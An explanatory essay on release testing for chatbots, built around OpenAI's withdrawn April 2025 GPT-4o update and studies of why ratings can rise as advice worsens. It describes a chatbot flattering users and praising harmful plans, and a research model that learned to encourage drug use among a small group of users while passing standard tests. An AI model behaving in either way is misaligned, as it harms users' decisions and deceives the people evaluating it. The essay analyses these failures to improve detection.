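# Can canary releases and staged rollouts detect changes for the worse in a chatbot's character, honesty or judgment?

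## What a canary release checks, and the two claims about chatbots

In a canary release, a small share of a software service's users or servers gets a new version for a limited time while the rest stay on the old one. Engineers compare the two to judge whether the change is safe before they release it more widely. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners carried underground, because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it overcame the miners. Internet companies use canary releases mainly to catch new versions that crash, slow down or return errors.

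Chatbots are software services too, and their developers change them often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch in May 2024. An update of this kind can make a chatbot more flattering, less truthful or poorer in judgment even while every server runs perfectly. Several chatbots got worse in such ways between 2023 and 2025, and people disagree about whether a canary release would have caught the faults.

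### One release, step by step

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives the fullest public account of the procedure. Engineers send a share of traffic, often a few percent, to the new version, called the canary. The users or servers that stay on the old version are the control. Monitoring software records the same measurements for both groups over the same period. If the canary does clearly worse than the control, the engineers pause the release and roll back, returning users to the earlier version. If the two groups look alike, the engineers widen the release.

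In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by 0.05 × 20% = 1 percentage point, a twentieth of the damage a full release would do. But a rise that small can be mistaken for ordinary noise, so engineers have to measure each version separately. The 20% error rate then stands out against the control.

A control also keeps differences between days from distorting the comparison. If a team replaces the old version outright on a Monday and compares the days before and after, it will mix up the effect of the release with the difference between weekend and weekday use. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, recommends using a fresh copy of the old version as the control, started at the same time as the canary, at the same size and with the same kind of traffic. It advises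 against using the servers already in production, since those have been running for longer and differ in small ways, such as how much data they hold in memory.

At Google, a program makes most of these comparisons. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system, which evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The tool that deploys a change sends the service a list of the canary and control machines. The service then runs a set of checks, each of which takes one measurement from both groups and applies a statistical test that returns either PASS or FAIL. A single failed check fails the release. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, and Davidovič and Beyer stress that it does not try to establish the canary's health in any absolute sense.

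### Staged rollouts, A/B tests and offline evaluations

A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users, with a check before each increase. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a typical sequence in which a new server program goes onto a few machines in one datacenter, then every machine there, then machines worldwide, with observation at each step. The canary release is the first step, but the term is used loosely. Google Cloud's *Deployment strategies* calls the whole progression a "canary deployment" and gives a release to 50% of traffic as an example.

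Canary releases differ even less from A/B tests. An A/B test randomly assigns live users to one of two versions and compares aggregate metrics, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". The two differ mostly in purpose. Engineers run a canary release to find out whether a change does harm, and would be content to see no difference. Product teams usually run an A/B test in the hope of finding an improvement, such as a page layout that people prefer. The purpose determines the metrics, the number of users and the length of the test. OpenAI's tests before a ChatGPT update combine features of both. The company gives a candidate model to a small number of users, as in a canary release, and then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, as in an A/B test. Whether OpenAI "used a canary" therefore depends on whether the word refers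 to the small exposure or to the screening for harm.

In an offline evaluation, developers run the new version on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and score the replies. OpenAI has such sets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Google's definition of canarying excludes this kind of test, since it excludes even artificial traffic sent to a live system. Google treats traffic teeing as a borderline case, in which the new version receives a copy of real requests and engineers study its responses but never send them to users. The distinction matters for chatbots because a fixed set of prompts covers only the situations its makers thought of, while a canary release tests the new version on whatever people type.

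### What the usual metrics cover

For a team's first canary analysis, Spinnaker's developers recommend measuring latency (the time a service takes to respond), errors (requests that fail) and saturation (how close a server is to its capacity). All three are operational metrics, a class that also includes crashes and memory use. The developers suggest three one-hour runs, each with at least 50 data points per metric. The software scores each run out of 100. A score below 75 ends the canary at once, and the final run must reach 95.

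The default checks in Google's service are similar, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. Google's handbook chapter lists correctness among the things one might measure on a simple web service, but it uses latency and the status codes with which a server reports success or failure, because a decline in those "most closely maps to an actual problem that impacts users". That choice is reasonable for a service that looks up product prices, because a price server that responds promptly and reports success has usually returned the right price.

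In Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, engineers first release a change to 1% of traffic or less for a few hours to a day and look only for acute failures, such as a fivefold increase in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. As the release expands to 10%, 50% and then all users, the larger groups allow finer comparisons, and the team checks guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever happens to the main metric. Spotify warns against using engagement metrics (how often people return, how long they stay) during the canary stage, because the sample is too small to show a meaningful difference and noisy figures lead to bad decisions. Under this approach, engineers would look for subtle changes in users' experience in the later stages, when 10% or 50% of users already have the new version.

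Canaries appear to work well on the faults they are designed to catch, though the figures come from the companies that built the tools. Davidovič and Beyer say Google's service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal review, and they report noticeably more such reviews among teams that do not use it. But they had trouble measuring the benefit, and teams that adopt the service may be more careful in other ways. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. They do not explain how Waze made the estimate or define an incident. Their article concerns latency, errors and saturation, so Waze probably counted failures of the running service. A release that sent drivers along slower routes without causing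 errors would be the closest equivalent in a navigation app to a chatbot that has begun to flatter users, and the estimate does not show whether a canary would stop such a release.

### Semantic regressions

A semantic regression is a change for the worse in what a chatbot says (its character, honesty, judgment or quality) while the service still runs normally. Suppose a woman writes that she plans to put her retirement savings into her brother-in-law's food truck, and that her husband is being negative about it. Last week's version would have asked how much she could afford to lose. The new version replies that the plan shows rare courage and that people with vision often meet resistance at home. She thanks it and transfers the money. The server logs a successful request, latency and memory use are normal, and nothing crashes. A canary analysis on the three recommended metrics would give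 the release a full score.

Four kinds of change can produce a regression like this:

- Training. Developers train the model further and alter the scores that make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 puts the fault here.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. One added sentence can redirect a chatbot across every topic, as an edit to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok did in May 2025.
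- Serving code, the software that runs the model and turns its calculations into text. A bug there can degrade the replies of a model that nobody has touched.
- Product settings, such as how long the model reasons by default or whether it remembers earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Engineers are used to canarying the third kind, serving code, as they do other software. The other three change the chatbot's behavior just as directly, but a company might not canary them.

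### The two claims

Optimists hold that standard release practice would have caught the regressions of 2023 to 2025. The strongest form of their case starts with the fact that nobody has to foresee a fault for a canary release to catch it. Real users ask questions that no test set contains, and a control group shows how the old version handles the same kind of traffic. Only a small share of users are exposed, so most are spared even if detection is slow. Teams can also monitor more than crashes and delays. Google's service accepts any measurement that can be expressed as a series of numbers over time, including a score for flattery. OpenAI partly agrees with the optimists. After the GPT-4o episode, it wrote that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems, such as a shift in tone, that its evaluations miss.

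The general form of the claim is hard to attribute to a named author. The nearest statement is by Hanchung Lee, in MLOps Community's *When Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (2025). (MLOps, short for machine learning operations, means running machine-learning systems in production.) Lee called the GPT-4o episode a "classic case of MLOps failure" and discussed three remedies. Feeding the new version a copy of real traffic would probably have revealed the excessive praise before any user saw it. A canary release to 1–5% of users would have limited the damage. An A/B test would have shown a measure such as "creepiness" or "sincerity" getting worse over several sessions. So even for Lee, the canary limits the damage, while detection depends on comparing replies offline or on a metric that few release systems have. He also blamed OpenAI for focusing too much on short-term signals such as thumbs-up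 ratings, which is close to the other side's argument.

Lee had little information when he wrote the piece. He first published it on 30 April 2025, two days before OpenAI disclosed that it had tried the update on a small group of users, and he attributed the problem to a change in the system prompt. When Grok misbehaved two weeks later, Lee again argued, in *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (2025), that canary releases should be the default, but he did not claim that one would have caught the fault.

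Skeptics reply that a canary detects only what its metrics measure. The usual metrics don't measure the content of a reply, as the food truck example shows. Metrics that do depend on content, such as ratings and return visits, may improve when the chatbot gets worse, since people tend to like being flattered. A canary judged by those metrics would do more harm than one that detected nothing, because it would give the release team a reason to go ahead. Skeptics can cite the April 2025 update, which did well in OpenAI's A/B tests. The company later wrote that these tests "didn't have the right signals". In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects the same problem wherever a developer relies on A/B tests or thumbs ratings as feedback. He predicts similar trouble beyond flattery, in any behavior where people would not, on reflection, endorse the version that scores best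 on average.

The two sides are often talking about different kinds of canary. The skeptics are right about a canary that measures latency, errors, saturation and perhaps user satisfaction. Lee means one that measures sincerity. The GPT-4o case isn't evidence against that kind, because OpenAI's tests included no such measure. Whether anyone can build a good enough one is still an open question. Davidovič and Beyer found good health metrics "surprisingly rare" even for ordinary services, because a suitable metric must hold steady while the system is healthy and move sharply when it is not. A score for honesty or judgment would have to meet that standard across conversations on subjects as different as tax returns and grief.

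### What has to go right

Detecting a semantic regression requires all five conditions to hold. To use an invented figure, if each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company can therefore be competent at every step and still miss a fault.

1. The change reaches a canary group while a control stays on the old version. This fails when a change goes around the release process. After the Grok incident xAI reported that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces.

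2. Something measures the behavior that got worse. No quantity of traffic helps if the only records are response times and error codes.

3. The difference is large enough to see in the sample and the time available. Google advises that the more varied the requests, the more traffic a canary needs, and few services receive requests as varied as a chatbot's. Caution can also work against detection. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein argues, in an article that SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarizes, that a slow rollout can hide a problem or make it harder to find.

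4. Engineers trace the difference to its cause. Google recommends running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals. A chatbot update often bundles several changes into one model, and OpenAI's early assessment of the April 2025 update was that each part had looked beneficial when tested alone.

5. Someone with the authority to stop the release does so. Davidovič and Beyer record incidents in which Google teams disregarded a failed canary and pushed a broken version anyway, and they trace many of these cases to distrust of complex automation. With a chatbot, the warning may be no more than an experienced tester's unease. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, places the company's biggest mistake at this point: its expert testers had sensed that something was off, and the company let favorable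 numbers overrule them.

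## What OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update showed

OpenAI tried its April 2025 update of GPT-4o on a small group of ChatGPT users before releasing it to everyone, and those users liked it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update because it flattered people. OpenAI described its tests on 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The two accounts agree on the course of events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had named the problem before launch.

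### How training came to favor flattery

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and teaches it to imitate good responses. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The model's character depends on which signals the developers use and how much weight they give each one.

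The April update combined changes to user feedback handling, memory and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

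OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak short story. A candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a gushing reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback has a quarter of the total weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.65 to 0.525. If user feedback has half the weight, the gushing reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, and training makes gushing more common. Two changes that each raised the weight part of the way could pass separate tests but together reverse the result. But OpenAI does evaluate the combined model before a launch, so it had a chance to see the effect.

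Users' approval had also shaped earlier versions of GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, cites unnamed people involved in the training. They said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. The thumbs signal therefore strengthened an existing pressure to give answers that users liked.

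### The checks before launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and ran A/B tests on those. The winner was a version that employees came to call HH. OpenAI's own account covers the checks as follows:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
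|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Deployment evaluation for sycophancy | Nothing, because OpenAI had none | None |
| Expert hands-on testing | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
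| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Positive |

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy evaluation is hard to excuse on technical grounds, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged the behavior. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company used its evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track progress over time, and they could not directly block a launch. In practice, a model could get worse in character or honesty without failing any check that could stop its release.

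The two accounts differ on what the expert testers found. OpenAI writes that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. An unnamed member said the team judged that HH felt off. HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees, also unnamed, told the reporters that the team had opened a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy.

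Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, and OpenAI acknowledges that employees had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy for some time. But the diagnosis depends on how much the testers knew. If they had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a way to turn it into evidence, but if they had already identified the fault, OpenAI had the evidence and released the update anyway.

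### What the A/B test measured

OpenAI reports only that the A/B test results "seemed to indicate" that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Four unnamed employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether people return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

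OpenAI has not published how many users were in the test, how long it ran, or the size of any difference. Some of this may still become public. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that state investigators have demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged and want details of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The design of the test made a favorable result likely. Training had rewarded responses that earned thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI also asked users in the test to choose between responses, the kind of judgment on which it had reportedly trained earlier updates. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on both measures, even if its answers were no better.

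Choosing among several candidates probably added to the effect. If the finalists differed in how much they flattered users, and users responded well to flattery, then choosing the most popular finalist would tend to select one of the more flattering ones. OpenAI used the test to find out which version people liked best, and nobody had defined a result that would count as harm to a user who was enjoying the conversation.

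OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' objections. It says it did so because of the positive signals from users, and it now calls that the wrong decision.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. The release notes described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. OpenAI did little to announce the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The rollout was nominally staged, but it took about a day, which is too short to learn whether people's use of the chatbot changes over a week. The only post-launch monitoring OpenAI describes took place on the two days after everyone had the new version.

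Complaints appeared almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that when one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000. It also describes ChatGPT praising the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions.

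By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had publicly suggested that the original prompt was at fault, but the company later said that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem and that the new wording was a stopgap.

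The full rollback started on Monday, 28 April. It took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Most users therefore had the update for three to four days, with the softened prompt for the last part of that time. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI says it monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over that weekend. It does not say whether the thumbs ratings or the rate at which users returned ever became unfavorable. If they stayed favorable while the screenshots spread, then people found the fault by reading conversations, not through these metrics.

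### The version that users went back to

The rollback returned users to a late-March version that employees called GG, probably the update dated 27 March in OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. While the problem was unfolding, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates, and To Vima's article also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding.

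Signs of trouble appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. GG came out only at the end of that month, so older versions may have prompted many of the emails.

The control for a canary release was therefore itself doubtful. Comparing HH with GG can show at most that HH flatters users more. If GG already flattered users too much, a version that flattered them equally, or slightly less but still too much, would have passed. To detect a fault that both versions share, OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit on how much sycophancy it would accept.

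### Why test users liked what others rejected

The favorable A/B test and the hostile reception may reflect the same mix of reactions, because an A/B test reports averages. If 55% of users had preferred HH, to use an invented figure, it would have won clearly, but 45% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, or 225 million people, would still have preferred the older version. A small fraction of them could have filled social media with complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, a description that doesn't cover quieter users. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said in a question session on Reddit that some people had appreciated the outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting.

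People in the test also couldn't see what the chatbot was telling everyone else. Someone who sincerely asks about her own business plan and hears that it is brilliant has a reason to believe the answer, while someone who sees the exchange in a stranger's screenshot has no stake in the plan and can see how foolish the praise is. As the complaints spread, users began to bait the chatbot with absurd ideas. To Vima's article quotes one who asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that he might be closer to it than he realized. Few people in an A/B test would have reason to ask such a question.

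OpenAI's first statement gave a different explanation. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first and later find them insincere. That probably explains part of the gap, but it fits the timing poorly, because the backlash came within two days and much of it concerned single replies. A longer A/B test might have shown regular users losing enthusiasm, but it might equally have shown more people returning every day, which OpenAI would have read as further good news. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributed without OpenAI's data.

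### What the case settles about canary releases

A canary release alone would not have caught the fault in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, compared the versions and got a favorable result. That test measured users' approval rather than harm, but a canary on the usual operational metrics would have done no better, since nothing in either account suggests that HH crashed, slowed down or returned errors. Enlarging the test group would only have measured approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

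Keeping the update at 1% of users for those same few days would have limited the harm to about 5 million people, based on OpenAI's weekly user figure. But it would also have cut the number of people who could notice and complain by a factor of 100. Public outcry was the most effective means of detection in this case, and it depended on giving the update to everyone.

OpenAI never ran a canary that measured sycophancy, so we don't know whether one would have worked. The company's explanation, that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, is accurate but incomplete. To its credit, OpenAI also admits that it overruled its own expert testers, which is harder for a company to admit than a missing measurement because it was a deliberate choice. The testers had picked up a signal that the A/B test lacked, and in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* Mowshowitz argues that they should have had a veto. He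 thinks that if the experts say a model feels off, the company must at least find out why before it launches. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the A/B results look good.

There are reasons to think that a direct measure of flattery would have caught the change. The flattery was crude enough that testers sensed it in conversation and the public recognized it in single replies. The live test had also produced replies to real users from both versions, which OpenAI could have compared. But the most damning screenshots came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, and the difference between HH and GG in ordinary conversations may have been much smaller. Nobody has published that comparison. OpenAI would also have needed a definition that separates flattery from deserved encouragement, and Jang said after the rollback that the company was still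 building metrics that could tell them apart.

Even a perfect sycophancy score would not have settled whether to release HH. OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against figures showing that people preferred HH and returned to it more often, and in April 2025 the company gave those figures priority over its experts' feelings about the model. A score might have carried more weight than those feelings, but it would have covered only one fault. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI tests for particular problems it has thought of and neglects worrying behavior in general. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the public was talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at being a sycophant. A model that flattered users more subtly could have won the same A/B test without prompting them to post about it.

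## Why approval and engagement can rise when behavior gets worse

The people who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update liked it, but the company had to withdraw it within days because it flattered them. Companies that run A/B tests knew about this kind of problem long before chatbots. They can't directly measure whether a new version serves people better, so they measure a proxy, something that usually goes along with it, such as ratings or return visits.

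A proxy metric works as long as a change moves it in the same direction as the goal. Making a chatbot's answers more accurate usually improves both the help people get and the ratings they give, but making the answers more flattering may raise ratings while the advice gets worse. When that happens, a team that relies on ratings will mistake the harm for an improvement.

A larger test doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 70% of rated conversations with the old version get a thumbs-up, against 72% for a new version that flatters more and advises worse. With 500 ratings for each version, the worse one will come out ahead about three times in four. With 5,000 ratings each, it will do so about 99 times in 100, and with 50,000, practically always. After the rollback, OpenAI promised, among other remedies, to let more users test models and give direct feedback before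 deployment. More feedback of the same kind would have the same bias, unless the company also asked different questions.

### The Bing search bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's top long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success on the measures that mattered most to its executives.

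When a search engine returns bad results, people who don't find what they want search again, which adds queries. They also click on more ads, because the ads look relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

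A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users isn't a useful metric in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous because it may rise when people are struggling and fall when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They give no figure for it during the bug, so only this reasoning supports its advantage in that case.

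Sessions per user is a suitable metric for a search engine because people use one to find things elsewhere. People may return to a chatbot because its answers are good, but also because it is pleasant to talk to. Users of the flattering GPT-4o update were reportedly more likely to come back each day, so sessions per user, which would probably have exposed Bing's bug, would have counted in the update's favor.

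Bing had other protections that carry over better to chatbots. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi's later textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (which shares its main title with the 2012 paper), explains that Bing weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, so a gain in revenue alone can't decide a test. The book also describes alerts for results that look too good to be true. One went off a few hours into a test of a new title layout because revenue was suspiciously high. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as software that logs each sale twice, but this time the 12% gain was real and worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The alert couldn't distinguish a good gain from a bad one, but it prompted someone to check. A chatbot team could likewise read a sample of the conversations before accepting an unexplained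 jump in approval.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

To test whether people reward flattery, researchers can randomly assign them to a flattering or a candid chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most outside readers had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

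The table gives the effect of the flattering version compared with the candid one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
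| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An A/B test on ratings and return visits would pick up only the last two rows and miss the effects on what people thought of themselves and planned to do. With about 800 people in each experiment, all of these differences were well beyond chance, so even a small live test could have produced a clear result in favor of the flattering version. The harm also showed in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read candid advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

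The study's design limits what we can conclude from it about a release. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral version, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. A real update usually changes replies less than that. Participants also only said they would return, and nobody checked whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants had short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were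 more likely to praise its objectivity.

The main evidence against this comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to talk to no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. The instructions increased that gap to 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

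These results are compatible if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level users like best. They compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average. Cheng and colleagues tested a range from disapproval up to roughly the commercial level of flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann went from the commercial level to far above it. The topics also differed, and being told you are right probably matters more after a personal quarrel than in a stock-market forecast. If this account is correct, whether more flattery raises or lowers approval depends on how flattering the old version already is, how much flattery the new one adds and what people are talking about. A team wouldn't know the direction in advance, and it could change from one release to the next.

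Conlon and Schwardmann also found that a chatbot can flatter users and still give useful advice. Compared with people who had no chatbot, users of the ordinary one moved away from their first leanings and did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer, probably because the chatbot supplied useful information along with its agreement. A release team, however, compares an old chatbot with a new one. The more sycophantic version moved people away from their first leanings less than the ordinary version did, and a canary release would need to detect that loss.

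### How users rate harmful conversations

In experiments, researchers set the topic and pay people to take part. The best evidence on ratings from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot. Two of its four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments, or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them. The patterns included the chatbot confirming a user's story of persecution and writing every message that someone sent to a romantic interest.

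Severe cases were rare. The most common severe form, distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms.

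The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually happened. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It fell well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's judgment or sent its words as their own. Many of these users expressed regret, with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

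These figures don't prove that users liked the harmful part of a conversation. Each rating covered the whole conversation, and there was no harmless version to compare it with. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But if users had noticed the harm and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

Replacing raw thumbs with a preference model, a program trained to score responses as human judges would, may not avoid the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 responses to each, and selected the responses the model scored highest. These included about as many harmful responses as a random selection would have. The scores didn't favor harmful deference, but they couldn't be used to detect it either.

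Conversation length may mislead in the same way as ratings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of people who had fallen into delusions while using chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. This correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, since a deeply involved user may both talk longer and declare love. But a team that counted longer chats as a success would still have scored these conversations highly.

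An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this might arise when they trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting, some of these users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character, encouraged them, and behaved well with everyone else. It often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

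If approval rises from 60% to 90% among 2% of users and stays the same among the rest, overall approval rises by 0.6 percentage points. The team would see a slight improvement, and 98 of every 100 users whose chats it might read would have had a good experience. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the simulation, which is old by the standards of the field and may have used more exploitable feedback than real users give.

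### When approval is a good guide

Developers still have good reasons to collect user metrics. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, as OpenAI points out. Many faults are easy for users to notice, such as refusing a harmless request, forgetting what the user said or writing code that doesn't run. Users can also leave for a competitor. Even flattery can lower approval, as it did among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, and the users who regretted their messages turned against the chatbot once they saw the consequences.

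User ratings can reflect a fault only if users can recognize it by the time they give the rating. They can usually recognize broken code by then, but they may not discover for months that advice about a marriage was bad, and they may never discover that a belief is false.

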